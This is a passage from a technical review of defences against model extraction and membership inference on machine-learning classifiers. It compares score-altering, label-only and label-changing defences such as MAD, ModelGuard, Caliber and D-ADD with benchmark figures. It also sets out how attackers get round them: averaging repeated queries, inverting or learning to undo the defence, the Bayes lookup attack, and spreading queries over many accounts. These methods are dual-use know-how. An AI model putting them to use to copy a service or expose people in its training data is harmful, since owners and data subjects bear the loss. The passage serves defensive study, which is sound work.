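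Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, used this approach to extract 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons. The best earlier label-only method had extracted four neurons, and would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps for this network. However, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the 2024 tests on trained models relied on reading the network's internal states to find the signs, so the experiment was not a complete attack from the outside.

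Ito and colleagues find the signs by reusing bends the attacker has already collected, without further queries. They report the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks of this type. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of inputs. Those inputs were random numbers rather than photographs of digits or clothes, so agreement on ordinary queries could differ. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any numbers as input, and that the service computes with high precision.

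Larger networks may be much harder to extract. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and that observing such a neuron switch becomes exponentially harder with depth. But *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up extraction by several orders of magnitude and extends it to LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude from this line of work that less precise outputs don't generally prevent such attacks.

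An attacker can't learn everything about the scores from labels, however many queries they send. Ito and colleagues point out that every label stays the same if the owner multiplies all the logits by a positive number or adds the same amount to each. Adding leaves the probabilities unchanged too, but multiplying changes them, because it amounts to changing the temperature. So even an attacker with a perfect copy of the decision boundaries wouldn't know how confident the original classifier is.

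### What the delay is worth

Hiding the scores makes most attacks slower and more expensive. Lee and colleagues reported in 2018 that image classification services charged about $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries. The last column of this table uses the lower price.

| Attack | Queries with true scores | Queries with labels only | Cost with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one record for membership | 1 | 2,500 | $2.50 |
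| Copying a CIFAR-10 classifier to 78% agreement | 4,800 | 19,200 | $19.20 |
| Copying a CIFAR-10 classifier without photographs | 20 million | 8 million | $8,000 |

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found a service that charged about $0.10 per 1,000 queries, which would bring the cost of testing one record down to $0.25. Costs like these won't deter someone who wants to know whether one particular person was in a hospital's training data, but they would deter someone from testing a million people at $2.50 each.

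The delay is more useful if the owner also watches for suspicious queries. Thousands of nearly identical photographs from one account should be easy to notice, and a limit on queries might stop the attack before it finishes. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that limits would work, because an attacker can spread the queries over many fake accounts. They also found that fewer than 100 queries per record could beat the gap attack by four percentage points. The gap attack takes one query, so neither a limit nor monitoring is likely to stop it.

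Returning only the label delays a well-informed attacker at least as much as altering the scores does, and it takes no extra computation.

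## Recovering the true scores from the altered ones

An attacker can trust the altered scores, ignore them, or try to work out the true scores from them. Recovering the true scores would give the attacker everything they could have learned from the undefended classifier.

An attacker's chances of recovering the true scores depend on how the owner alters them. Random noise tends to cancel out over many queries, and a fixed formula may be reversible. An attacker who can run the defence on their own computer can also train a program to undo it.

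### Averaging repeated queries

Suppose the true scores for a photograph are 0.50 for "dog" and 0.30 for "wolf". For each query, the owner moves a random amount of probability, at most 0.09, from one of these classes to the other. "Dog" always stays ahead, and the noise in each score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of about 0.052.

An attacker can send the photograph M times and average the answers. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of M draws has variance Mσ². Dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M², which leaves σ²/M. The typical error is therefore

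σ/√M.

The error is about 0.010 after 25 queries, 0.005 after 100, and 0.001 after about 2,700. For Gaussian noise on the logits, Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers has a smaller worst-case error.

Keeping the label can stop the noise from averaging out to zero. Suppose the true scores are 0.41 for "dog" and 0.40 for "wolf", and the owner redraws any noise that would put "wolf" ahead. Nearly all of the remaining draws raise "dog" relative to "wolf", so the average score for "dog" settles at about 0.45 instead of 0.41. Tang and colleagues point out that averaging then turns the random defence into a fixed one, which the attacker can try to invert.

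An attacker who cares about one record needs only a few queries to average its scores. Someone copying the classifier needs scores for many photographs, and at 25 queries per photograph, 50,000 queries cover only 2,000 photographs.

### When fixed noise stops this, and when it doesn't

The owner can return the same answer to exact repeats by reusing stored answers or by computing the noise from the input, as MemGuard does with its one-time randomness. The attacker's error then stays at σ no matter how many times they send the same photograph.

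An attacker can get around this by changing the photograph slightly each time. If each version gets its own independent noise, averaging the scores again reduces the noise, though the versions' true scores differ slightly.

Designers of private databases have met the same problem. Diffix, a system that answers statistical questions about personal data, adds "sticky" noise that stays the same when someone repeats a question. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes how an analyst could get round this by asking how many people in a department are 30 and how many are not, then doing the same for 31, 32 and so on. Each pair of answers adds up to the number of people in the department, with new noise, so averaging these sums would cancel much of the noise. Diffix therefore gives each condition its own noise, so the noise for the department is the same in every question and doesn't average out.

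A classifier's owner could make the alteration depend on the true scores instead of the exact pixels, so that two nearly identical photographs would usually get the same alteration. But this can create another leak. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) shows that the noise Diffix added to database answers depended on the data in a way that let an attacker infer a person's private attributes from the noise.

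Averaging over varied inputs can also produce approximate scores from a service that returns only labels. Tang and colleagues tested an attacker who sends three randomly cropped and flipped versions of each photograph. If two come back as "dog" and one as "wolf", the attacker trains the copy on scores of 0.67 and 0.33. Against such a service, this raised the copy's accuracy from 72.5% to 75.8% on Caltech256 and from 55.5% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100. It helped much less against MAD, and against ModelGuard-W it made the copy slightly worse on three of the four datasets. Those defences probably shift the scores of similar photographs in similar directions, so averaging doesn't cancel the errors.

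### Inverting a fixed formula

A formula that gives every true vector a different altered vector offers little protection once the attacker knows the formula, because the attacker can reverse it. Reverse Sigmoid gives some true vectors the same altered vector. In the earlier two-class example, a returned score of 0.78 could come from a true score of 0.87 or 0.99. But the attacker still learns a lot. If the two are equally likely, the best guess is 0.93, which is off by 0.06 in either case, while using the returned score as the guess would be off by 0.09 or 0.21.

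Lee and colleagues tested inversion on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who had 16,670 pairs of true and altered vectors. They tried a linear regression and a small neural network. Both recovered some of the lost information, and the network recovered more, but it did worse on heavily altered vectors. A copy of the classifier trained on the network's output agreed with the original on only 22% of images, compared with 40% for a copy trained on the altered scores and 78% for one trained on labels.

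### Learning to undo the defence

The attacker in that test started with true vectors from the service, which a real attacker wouldn't have. In *D-DAE*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem with shadow models, which are small classifiers that the attacker trains. The attacker applies the owner's defence to their outputs to produce as many pairs of true and altered vectors as needed. The attacker then uses these pairs to train a network, the restorer, to estimate the true vector from an altered one, runs the service's answers through it, and trains a copy on the results. An attacker who doesn't know which defence the owner uses can try to identify it with a separate detector.

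An attacker who wants to infer membership can skip recovering the true scores. They can add the defence to their shadow models and train the attack model directly on the altered score vectors, as the attackers in the HAMP tests did.

In Tang and colleagues' tests on Caltech256, the restorer undid most of MAD's effect, raising the copy's accuracy from 66.2% to 80.2%, compared with 83.0% for a copy of an undefended service. Against ModelGuard-W, the linear-programming defence, the restorer lowered the copy's accuracy from 56.0% to 51.0%. The shadow models may have caused this drop, since small classifiers can produce quite different scores from the service's. With better training pairs, the same kind of restorer raised the copy's accuracy to 73.2%.

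### The Bayes attack

Tang and colleagues also designed a stronger attack that needs no restorer:

1. List possible true vectors and run the defence on each one. Store every pair in a lookup table.
2. When the service returns an altered vector, find all the entries whose altered vector is the same or almost the same.
3. Average the true vectors in those entries.

If the table is complete and reflects how often each true vector occurs, this average is the Bayes estimator, the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

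The attack works well against ModelGuard-W even though that defence can return the same output for different true vectors. With a budget of 0.4, it returns (0.30, 0.30, 0.15, 0.25) for both (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05). An attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to these two can guess their midpoint, which is an L1 distance of only 0.05 from each, while the returned vector is 0.40 from each. To stop the attack, a defence has to return the same output for true vectors that are far apart.

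A complete table would be impossibly large, so Tang and colleagues used one million entries, made up of 20 random variations of the true vector for each of the 50,000 queries. A real attacker couldn't build this table without already knowing the true vectors. They reply that the attacker isn't told which vector belongs to which photograph and that the variations are fairly wide, but the table still gives the attacker an advantage.

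The attacker must also be able to run the owner's exact defence. For Reverse Sigmoid, the attacker needs to know two numbers, but for MAD they need the weights of the owner's surrogate network, which the owner could keep secret.

*ADS-C* relies on a secret of this kind. For each query, two hidden networks determine how far to shift each class's score, and the defence applies as much of the shift as it can while keeping the top class ahead. On CIFAR-10, copies of the model reached 51.8% accuracy when trained on the altered scores and 81.6% when trained on labels alone. Repeating a query doesn't help an attacker, because the answer never changes. But no attacker in these tests tried to recover the true scores, which the paper leaves for future work. The paper does note that when the top two classes are nearly tied, the defence can change the scores very little, so it generally returns the true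 ones, and an attacker who knows this can recognise those answers as genuine.

### A limit on what any attacker can recover

Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the attacker's error that applies to every method of recovery. For one answer with K scores, it is

E‖guess − y‖² ≥ (K / 2πe) · exp(2h/K).

The left side is the average squared distance between the attacker's guess and the true vector. On the right, h is the conditional entropy, which measures how spread out the possible true vectors are once the attacker has seen the altered one.

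The proof has three steps:

1. The best guess is the mean of the possible true vectors. Its expected squared error is the sum of the variances of the K scores.
2. That sum is at least K times the Kth root of the determinant of the covariance matrix. The determinant reflects the volume over which the possibilities are spread.
3. For a given determinant, no distribution has more entropy than a Gaussian. High entropy therefore requires a large determinant, which requires a large error.

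If the attacker learns from an answer only that a single score lies in a range of width w, with every value equally likely, then h = ln w and the bound is w²/(2πe), or about 0.059w². The attacker's mean squared error is w²/12, or about 0.083w². For a range from 0.50 to 0.70, the root-mean-square error is 0.058, and the bound guarantees that it is at least 0.048.

The published formula needs a small correction. Because the scores sum to 1, the others determine the last one, so the set of possible score vectors has zero volume in K dimensions and the bound is zero. Leaving out one score and replacing K with K − 1 fixes this.

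### ModelGuard-S

The bound suggests that the owner should make h as large as possible while keeping the label and staying within the distortion budget ε. This is equivalent to minimising the mutual information between the true and altered scores, which is how much one reveals about the other. Without the label constraint, this is a standard problem in data compression, and a common approach is to replace many vectors with a few representative ones.

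Tang and colleagues do this in ModelGuard-S, which keeps a separate list of vectors for each label. For each query, the owner follows these steps:

1. Compute the true vector and find the list for its label.
2. If no vector in the list is within an L1 distance of ε, add the true vector to the end of the list.
3. Return the first vector in the list that is within ε.

Every vector in the "dog" list has "dog" on top, so the label can't change, and no answer can exceed the budget. The method doesn't calculate h, and Tang and colleagues don't prove that it reaches the maximum. A query that adds a vector to the list also gets its true scores back, though this becomes rare after the first few thousand queries.

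Suppose ε is 0.4 and the "dog" list starts with (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). The owner returns that vector for all three of these photographs.

| True scores | Distance from the returned vector | Distance from the attacker's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) | 0 | 0.20 |
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.20 | 0 |
| (0.70, 0.10, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If the attacker knows that these are the only possibilities and that they are equally likely, the Bayes attack gives their average, (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05). This reduces the average error from 0.20 to 0.13. More computing power cannot reduce it further, because the attacker sees the same answer in all three cases.

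The owner returns the first suitable vector instead of the nearest because the nearest can change as the list grows. An attacker who repeated a query could then get two different answers and average them. Tang and colleagues tested this by sending 50,000 queries twice to a version that returned the nearest vector. On Caltech256, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging cut the mean error for those answers from 0.300 to 0.193. Returning the first suitable vector prevents this because vectors added to the end of the list never affect earlier choices.

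An attacker might still learn something by treating the vectors in the list as extra labels. They could gradually alter a photograph until the returned vector switches, much as HopSkipJump searches for the point where the label changes. Tang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Results against the strongest attacks

Tang and colleagues ran seven attacks against each defence, using the same 50,000 photographs and distortion limits as in their tests on copiers who trusted the scores. The attacks included one that used only labels, two versions of the restorer and the Bayes attack. The table shows the accuracy of the best copy that any attack produced. ModelGuard-S and ModelGuard-W both had a budget of 1.0.

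| Defence | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 87.9% |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 82.8% | 71.4% | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| MAD with the label constraint | 82.8% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| Rounding to one decimal place | 81.8% | 66.3% | 64.8% | 87.4% |
| ModelGuard-W | 80.8% | 67.7% | 62.5% | 85.6% |
| ModelGuard-S | 75.2% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 85.4% |
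| Returning only the label | 75.8% | 53.3% | 61.2% | 86.2% |

Reverse Sigmoid and MAD offer almost no protection against a copier who tries to recover the true scores. ModelGuard-W, which did best against copiers who trusted the altered scores, lowers the copy's accuracy by only two to four percentage points. ModelGuard-S resists recovery much better. On Caltech256, the copy reached 71.7% accuracy when the copier simply trusted the altered scores, and the most sophisticated attack raised that by only 3.5 points.

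On three datasets, ModelGuard-S appears to defend better than returning only the label. This should be impossible, because an attacker can always discard the scores. The apparent advantage comes from an attack missing from the tests. The best attack on the label-only service averaged the labels of cropped and flipped photographs. It would work equally well on the labels from ModelGuard-S, but Tang and colleagues averaged the altered scores instead. With that attack included, ModelGuard-S would be no better than the label-only service on those three datasets and 2.2 points worse on CUB200.

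Altered scores can help an attacker more than labels alone. When the attacker had only 1,000 real images and generated the rest, the best copy of the Caltech256 classifier reached 43.3% against ModelGuard-S, 32.0% against the label-only service, and 63.2% with no defence.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test a complete Bayes attack. The entropy bound would still apply to such an attack, but they don't calculate the bound for ModelGuard-S, so it isn't clear how much error it guarantees.

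### What is left for honest customers

The entropy bound applies to anyone who sees only the altered scores, including honest customers. A customer who knows the defence can calculate the same best guess as the attacker, but can't do better. In the example with three photographs, suppose a customer accepts "dog" only if its true score is above 0.65. The third photograph qualifies, but the customer can't distinguish it from the other two.

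The loss depends on what the customer uses the scores for. Tang and colleagues measured how well the top score separated familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, using AUROC, the probability that a random familiar photograph gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. When the service returned only labels, AUROC was 0.5, which is no better than guessing. With ModelGuard-S, it stayed at 0.8 or more for budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases at 0.7 or more for budgets up to 1.5. The altered scores therefore remained useful for this task, while giving a copier with 50,000 photographs little more than the labels would.

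A customer and a copier may need different information, so an owner can hinder the copier while still serving the customer. A customer can detect unfamiliar photographs from the top score alone, while a copier benefits from knowing how the other classes compare. An owner whose customers use only the top score could return it unchanged and divide the rest equally, turning (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) into (0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17), to two decimal places. This always keeps the label and hides the photograph's resemblance to a wolf. But it would do little against membership inference, because the top score often reveals that a photograph was in the training data.

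## Defences that let some labels change

Someone copying a classifier can ignore misleading scores and train on the labels, as long as the labels are reliable. If some labels are wrong too, the copier can't tell which to trust. Honest customers can't either, so it matters how many wrong labels a defence needs and who receives them.

### The case for unreliable labels

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of that name to protect language models from copying. A 2026 version for classifiers deliberately allows the top-1 label to change. Its designer argues that if a defence always kept that label, a copier could get round it by training on the label, whereas occasional changes leave the copier unsure which labels are reliable.

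The original method barely works on classifiers, because they usually give one class nearly all the probability. The median total for all the other classes was 0.20 on CIFAR-100 and 0.09 on CIFAR-10, which left little to rearrange, and copies lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The new version therefore changes the scores in three steps:

1. Soften confident answers. The temperature rises with the amount by which the top score exceeds a threshold, and less confident answers stay as they are.
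2. Use a small stand-in for the copy to find changes that would harm its training, and apply them to every logit except the top one.
3. Shuffle the resulting probabilities at random among the classes other than the original top class.

Suppose the true scores are (0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01) for dog, wolf, fox and cat. A temperature of 4 softens them to (0.48, 0.20, 0.16, 0.16). If the next step adds 1 to the logit for "wolf", the scores become (0.36, 0.41, 0.11, 0.11) and the label changes. Without the softening, the same addition would have left "dog" far ahead.

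The full defence lowered the accuracy of copies by about 18 points on CIFAR-100 (from roughly 44% to 26%, a relative fall of 41%) and 27 points on CIFAR-10 (from roughly 79% to 52%, a relative fall of 34%). A version without the softening achieved about 63% of the reduction, with 74% of the loss in the service's own accuracy.

The shuffle may undo some of the uncertainty. If the owner draws a new shuffle for every query, a copier can send the same photograph twice and look for the score that hasn't moved, which belongs to the original top class. Storing and reusing answers would prevent this. *ADS-C* also argues that softening illustrates the mechanism but isn't a viable defence, because it shrinks every margin while giving the defence more probability to corrupt.

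### Wrong labels for everyone

The simplest defence of this kind changes a fixed share of labels at random. Podhajski and colleagues tested it against their attack on graph networks, changing 10% of the labels. With 100 queries, the accuracy of the attacker's copy fell only from 91.2% to 90.0% on the Physics dataset and from 82.5% to 79.1% on Reddit. The original Physics classifier was right 96.0% of the time, so with 10% of its labels changed it would be right about 87% of the time, which is less often than the copy.

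Random errors do little harm to the copier because training averages over many examples. If one dog photograph in ten comes back with a random label, "dog" is still by far the most common label for such photographs. An honest customer who sends a single photograph has no other labels to average out an error. Errors hurt the copier more when labels are scarce. With only ten queries on the Pubmed dataset, the copy's score fell from 67.0% to 57.2%, though results varied a lot between runs.

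Caliber, the defence that adds Gaussian noise to the logits, gives the owner finer control. Let g_j be the top logit's lead over class j. Wang and colleagues show that the probability of keeping the label is

P(label kept) = ∫ φ(u) ∏_{j≠top} Φ(g_j/σ + u) du,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The formula fixes the noise on the top logit at uσ, multiplies the probabilities that each rival stays behind, and averages over u. The owner can average this curve over a set of test inputs and read off the σ that gives a chosen rate of agreement. When Wang and colleagues did this for 25 models, with targets between 60% and 90%, the results were off by an average of 0.08%.

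To set accuracy instead, they fit a separate curve. They then trained copies of a CIFAR-100 classifier on its noisy scores.

| Share of its accuracy the service keeps | Service's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no noise) | 64.0% | 59.7% |
| 95% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| 85% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| 75% | 47.2% | 49.3% |

At every setting, the service lost more accuracy than the copy did. At the strongest, the copy was again better than the service.

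A copier can recover almost all the accuracy lost to the noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers. In a separate run at the 75% setting, the copy's accuracy was 50.0% with one query per image, 56.9% with four and 60.4% with 16, against 60.5% with no defence. When the noise depended only on the input, repeated queries returned the same answer, and 16 queries per image gave 50.3%.

The same noise can protect a service that returns only labels. When the noise lowered the service's accuracy to about 47%, a copy trained on its labels reached 44.9%, compared with 60.5% for a copy trained on the true labels. Taking a majority vote over 64 repeats of each query raised the first copy's accuracy to 56.0%.

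These drawbacks would be hard to justify if they affected every customer. Wang and colleagues intend the noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged as suspicious, as a milder penalty than a ban.

### Choosing wrong labels that do more harm

Orekondy and colleagues' defence, MAD, chooses its errors to mislead the copy's training. Without the label constraint, it moves the scores towards certainty in the single class that would most change the direction of the copy's training step. If that class is "cat", the label for the scores (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) changes once the L1 distance exceeds 0.59, and the label for (0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01) changes once it exceeds 0.96. As the budget grows, the labels of uncertain answers therefore change first, and those of confident answers change close together as the budget approaches 1.

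Just below that point, MAD can greatly reduce a copy's accuracy with little loss to the service's own. It cut the accuracy of an MNIST copy from 99.1% to 69.8% while the service lost less than one percentage point, and that of a CUB200 copy from 65.1% to 41.9% while the service lost two points. Random noise and differentially private training each had to lower the service's accuracy by tens of points to push a copy below 70%, compared with one point for MAD.

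Those copiers relied on the scores, but Orekondy and colleagues also tested one on CIFAR-10 who used only the labels. The label-preserving version of MAD gave no protection against this attack, while the unconstrained version still lowered the copy's accuracy by nine points. The two versions differ only in the label constraint, so this is the best direct evidence for giving up the guarantee.

### Wrong labels for unfamiliar queries

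A model's owner can avoid most of the harm to customers by giving wrong answers only to people who seem to be copying the model. Copiers often lack images like those in the training data, so they send unrelated or artificial ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, use this difference to decide which queries get wrong answers.

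They first train the classifier to give nearly equal scores to unrelated images, so that a low top score signals an unfamiliar input. They also train a second network to give wrong answers. If f is the classifier's output, f̂ the second network's and τ a threshold on the top score, the customer receives

ỹ = (1 − α)f + αf̂, where α = 1/(1 + exp(1000(top score − τ))).

The factor of 1,000 makes this work almost like a switch. With τ = 0.60, a query with a top score of 0.61 gets the true answer, and one with a top score of 0.59 gets the wrong answer.

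Kariyappa and Qureshi compared Adaptive Misinformation with MAD on a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. They used settings at which either defence lowered the service's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91% for honest customers. The copy reached 63.6% accuracy against MAD and 14.3% against Adaptive Misinformation. At settings that reduced the service's accuracy by less than half a point, Adaptive Misinformation still lowered copies' accuracy by up to 40%.

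This defence mainly harms customers with unusual inputs. A blurry photograph or a rare breed of dog may get a top score of 0.55, and a customer who saw that score could ask a person to check. The defence instead gives the customer a deliberately wrong answer. A copier could try to spot the wrong answers by their lower confidence, so Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest making the confidence of true and false answers look alike. Honest customers would then also be unable to use low confidence as a sign that an answer needs checking.

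Judging whole accounts instead of single queries reduces this problem. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes D-ADD, which stores the classifier's internal representations of each account's latest 64 queries (256 for CIFAR-100). The defence groups these by predicted class, compares each group's mean and spread with those of the training data, and adds up the differences, giving more weight to classes with more queries. If the total is too high, the defence returns random labels to that account.

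A single odd photograph hardly affects the total, but a customer whose photographs are all odd still risks getting random labels. To test this, Mei and colleagues used handwritten digits from a different collection as the honest queries to an MNIST classifier. They set the threshold so that 95% of the honest queries passed and the other 5% would get random labels. A detector that used only each query's confidence then let through 57% of the malicious queries, while D-ADD let through 8%, or 14% if the honest customers sent only three of the ten digits.

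### Can a copier pass as a customer?

All these detectors assume that copiers send more unusual queries than customers do, and Mei and colleagues call this their fundamental assumption. They tested their defence against copiers who hid their queries among genuine ones. For CIFAR-10, the copier mixed 5,000 genuine images with nine times as many unrelated ones. The copy reached 25.9% accuracy, compared with 89.3% without the defence.

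But the same copier did much better when it sent only the genuine images, producing a copy with 70.8% accuracy. Mei and colleagues count this as a success for D-ADD, because the unrelated queries did not help the copier. The result also means that the defence depends on how many realistic inputs outsiders can find, and medical scans are harder to find than photographs of dogs.

Cheng and colleagues think the assumption is becoming less reliable, since companies now train models on large public datasets that copiers can also use. The number of queries may not reveal copiers either. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic of campaigns to copy its Claude models through more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

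Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, still assume that attackers' queries look unlike the training data. They distort a graph network's internal calculations only when a query's structure looks unlike the training graphs. They don't add noise to every query because an error at one node spreads to its neighbours.

### Wrong labels near the boundary

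Many copiers locate the decision boundary by sending inputs on either side of it, so an owner could make the labels unreliable only there. Boundary differential privacy does this for classifiers with two classes. According to *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022), the owner flips the label of any input within a distance δ of the boundary with probability

½ − √(e^(2t) − 1) / (2 + 2e^t),

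where a smaller t gives more protection. At t = 0 the label is a coin toss, and as t grows the flips disappear. The original experiments used t = 0.01 and, by that paper's account, flipped 48% of labels in the zone (the formula gives about 46%).

A copier can still repeat a query and take the majority answer. If the right label comes back 52% of the time, about 1,700 repeats are enough to identify it with 95% confidence. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) notes that, in the defence's own tests, extraction could come close to 90% with many queries. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, describes how a query-flooding attack then broke the defence, and how its inventors proposed adding monitoring. Another remedy is to store answers, and *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized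 Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the defence fails against this attack unless it does so.

Customers far from the boundary are unaffected, but a loan applicant or patient close to it gets an answer little better than a coin toss. Storing the answers would make a wrong one permanent. Caliber's noise also affects inputs near the boundary more than others, though less strongly. At the 75% setting on CIFAR-100, it changed 42.6% of labels overall and 72.8% in the fifth of inputs with the smallest margins. Wang and colleagues advise owners to check whether their detectors flag some groups more than others and not to use the noise in safety-critical services.

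### Serving a different classifier

MISLEADER, the group of models trained to be hard to copy, changes labels without adding noise or trying to recognise copiers. Cheng and colleagues average the outputs of three networks with different designs. Training alternates between each network and a simulated copier, which learns from cropped, flipped and recoloured training images.

MISLEADER tests its defence against copiers who generate their own images and use only the labels, with 8 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 10 million for CIFAR-100. Depending on the copy's design, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by 8 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 17 on CIFAR-100. The service became slightly more accurate. Some of that gain probably comes from averaging three networks, which an owner could do without any defence, so a comparison with an undefended ensemble would better measure the defence's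 effect on the service's accuracy.

The next table gives results for label-only copiers on CIFAR-100. The copiers facing MAD, MISLEADER and D-ADD used the same type of attack, while those facing Caliber had real images.

| Defence | Service's accuracy | Label-only copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Caliber | 64.0% → about 47% | 60.5% → 44.9% |
| MAD, no label constraint | 76.7% → 75.4% | 72.6% → 71.8% |
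| MISLEADER | 76.7% → 78.2% | 72.6% → 55.8% |
| D-ADD | 74.5% → 74.4% | 68.7% → 1.3% |

MAD hardly affects this copier, lowering the copy's accuracy by less than one point in the same tests on CIFAR-10. MAD's nine-point advantage on that dataset may therefore not carry over to other attacks. Against Caliber, the customer loses about as much as the copier.

D-ADD looks by far the best, but its small loss of accuracy is for customers whose images come from the same collection as the training data. An owner who knows what honest queries look like, and whose data is hard to find elsewhere, has good reason to give up the guarantee for suspicious accounts. Giving it up for everyone is much harder to defend, unless the replacement is as accurate as the original, as with MISLEADER. Even then, the replacement can give individual customers wrong labels where the original was right.

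### Membership inference needs a different model

Changing labels at random protects the people in the training data even less. The gap attack, which depends on the difference between training and test accuracy, was right 74.1% of the time on the Texas100 hospital records. Changing 10% of all labels at random would lower both accuracies by about a tenth, and the attack would still be right about 71.7% of the time. To protect people better, the owner has to narrow the gap further, usually by training the classifier differently.

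*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* compares several such defences on classifiers trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. With most of them, even the gap attack could reach 60% accuracy or more. Only strong L2 regularisation and differentially private training consistently reduced membership leakage.

L2 regularisation adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. This penalises large weights and so limits overfitting. It worked when λ was 1 or more.

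Differentially private training usually caps the size of each record's contribution to a training step and then adds random noise to the total. The strength of its guarantee depends on a privacy parameter, also written ε but unrelated to the distortion budget. Apart from a small failure probability, no outcome of training can be more than e^ε times as likely with a record as without it. If half of the candidates are members, no attack can then be right more than

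e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

of the time. This is 73% for ε = 1. It applies to label-only attacks too, because the limit is on the model and not on what the owner returns.

Both methods prevented membership inference but greatly reduced test accuracy, because the classifiers learned too little from their data. When the private classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones, ε was above 100, and under the formula an attack could then be right practically every time.

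Starting from a network already trained on other data, which was CIFAR-100 in the experiments, reduces this drawback. When only the network's last layer was retrained, attackers could do no better than the gap attack. Combining this approach with private training gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy, but the approach requires other data that is relevant and not private. Private training and strong L2 regularisation also protected people with unusual records.

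These methods change some labels compared with ordinary training, but they do so before deployment, so customers can test the classifier before relying on it. The owner can still guarantee that later changes to the scores won't alter its labels.
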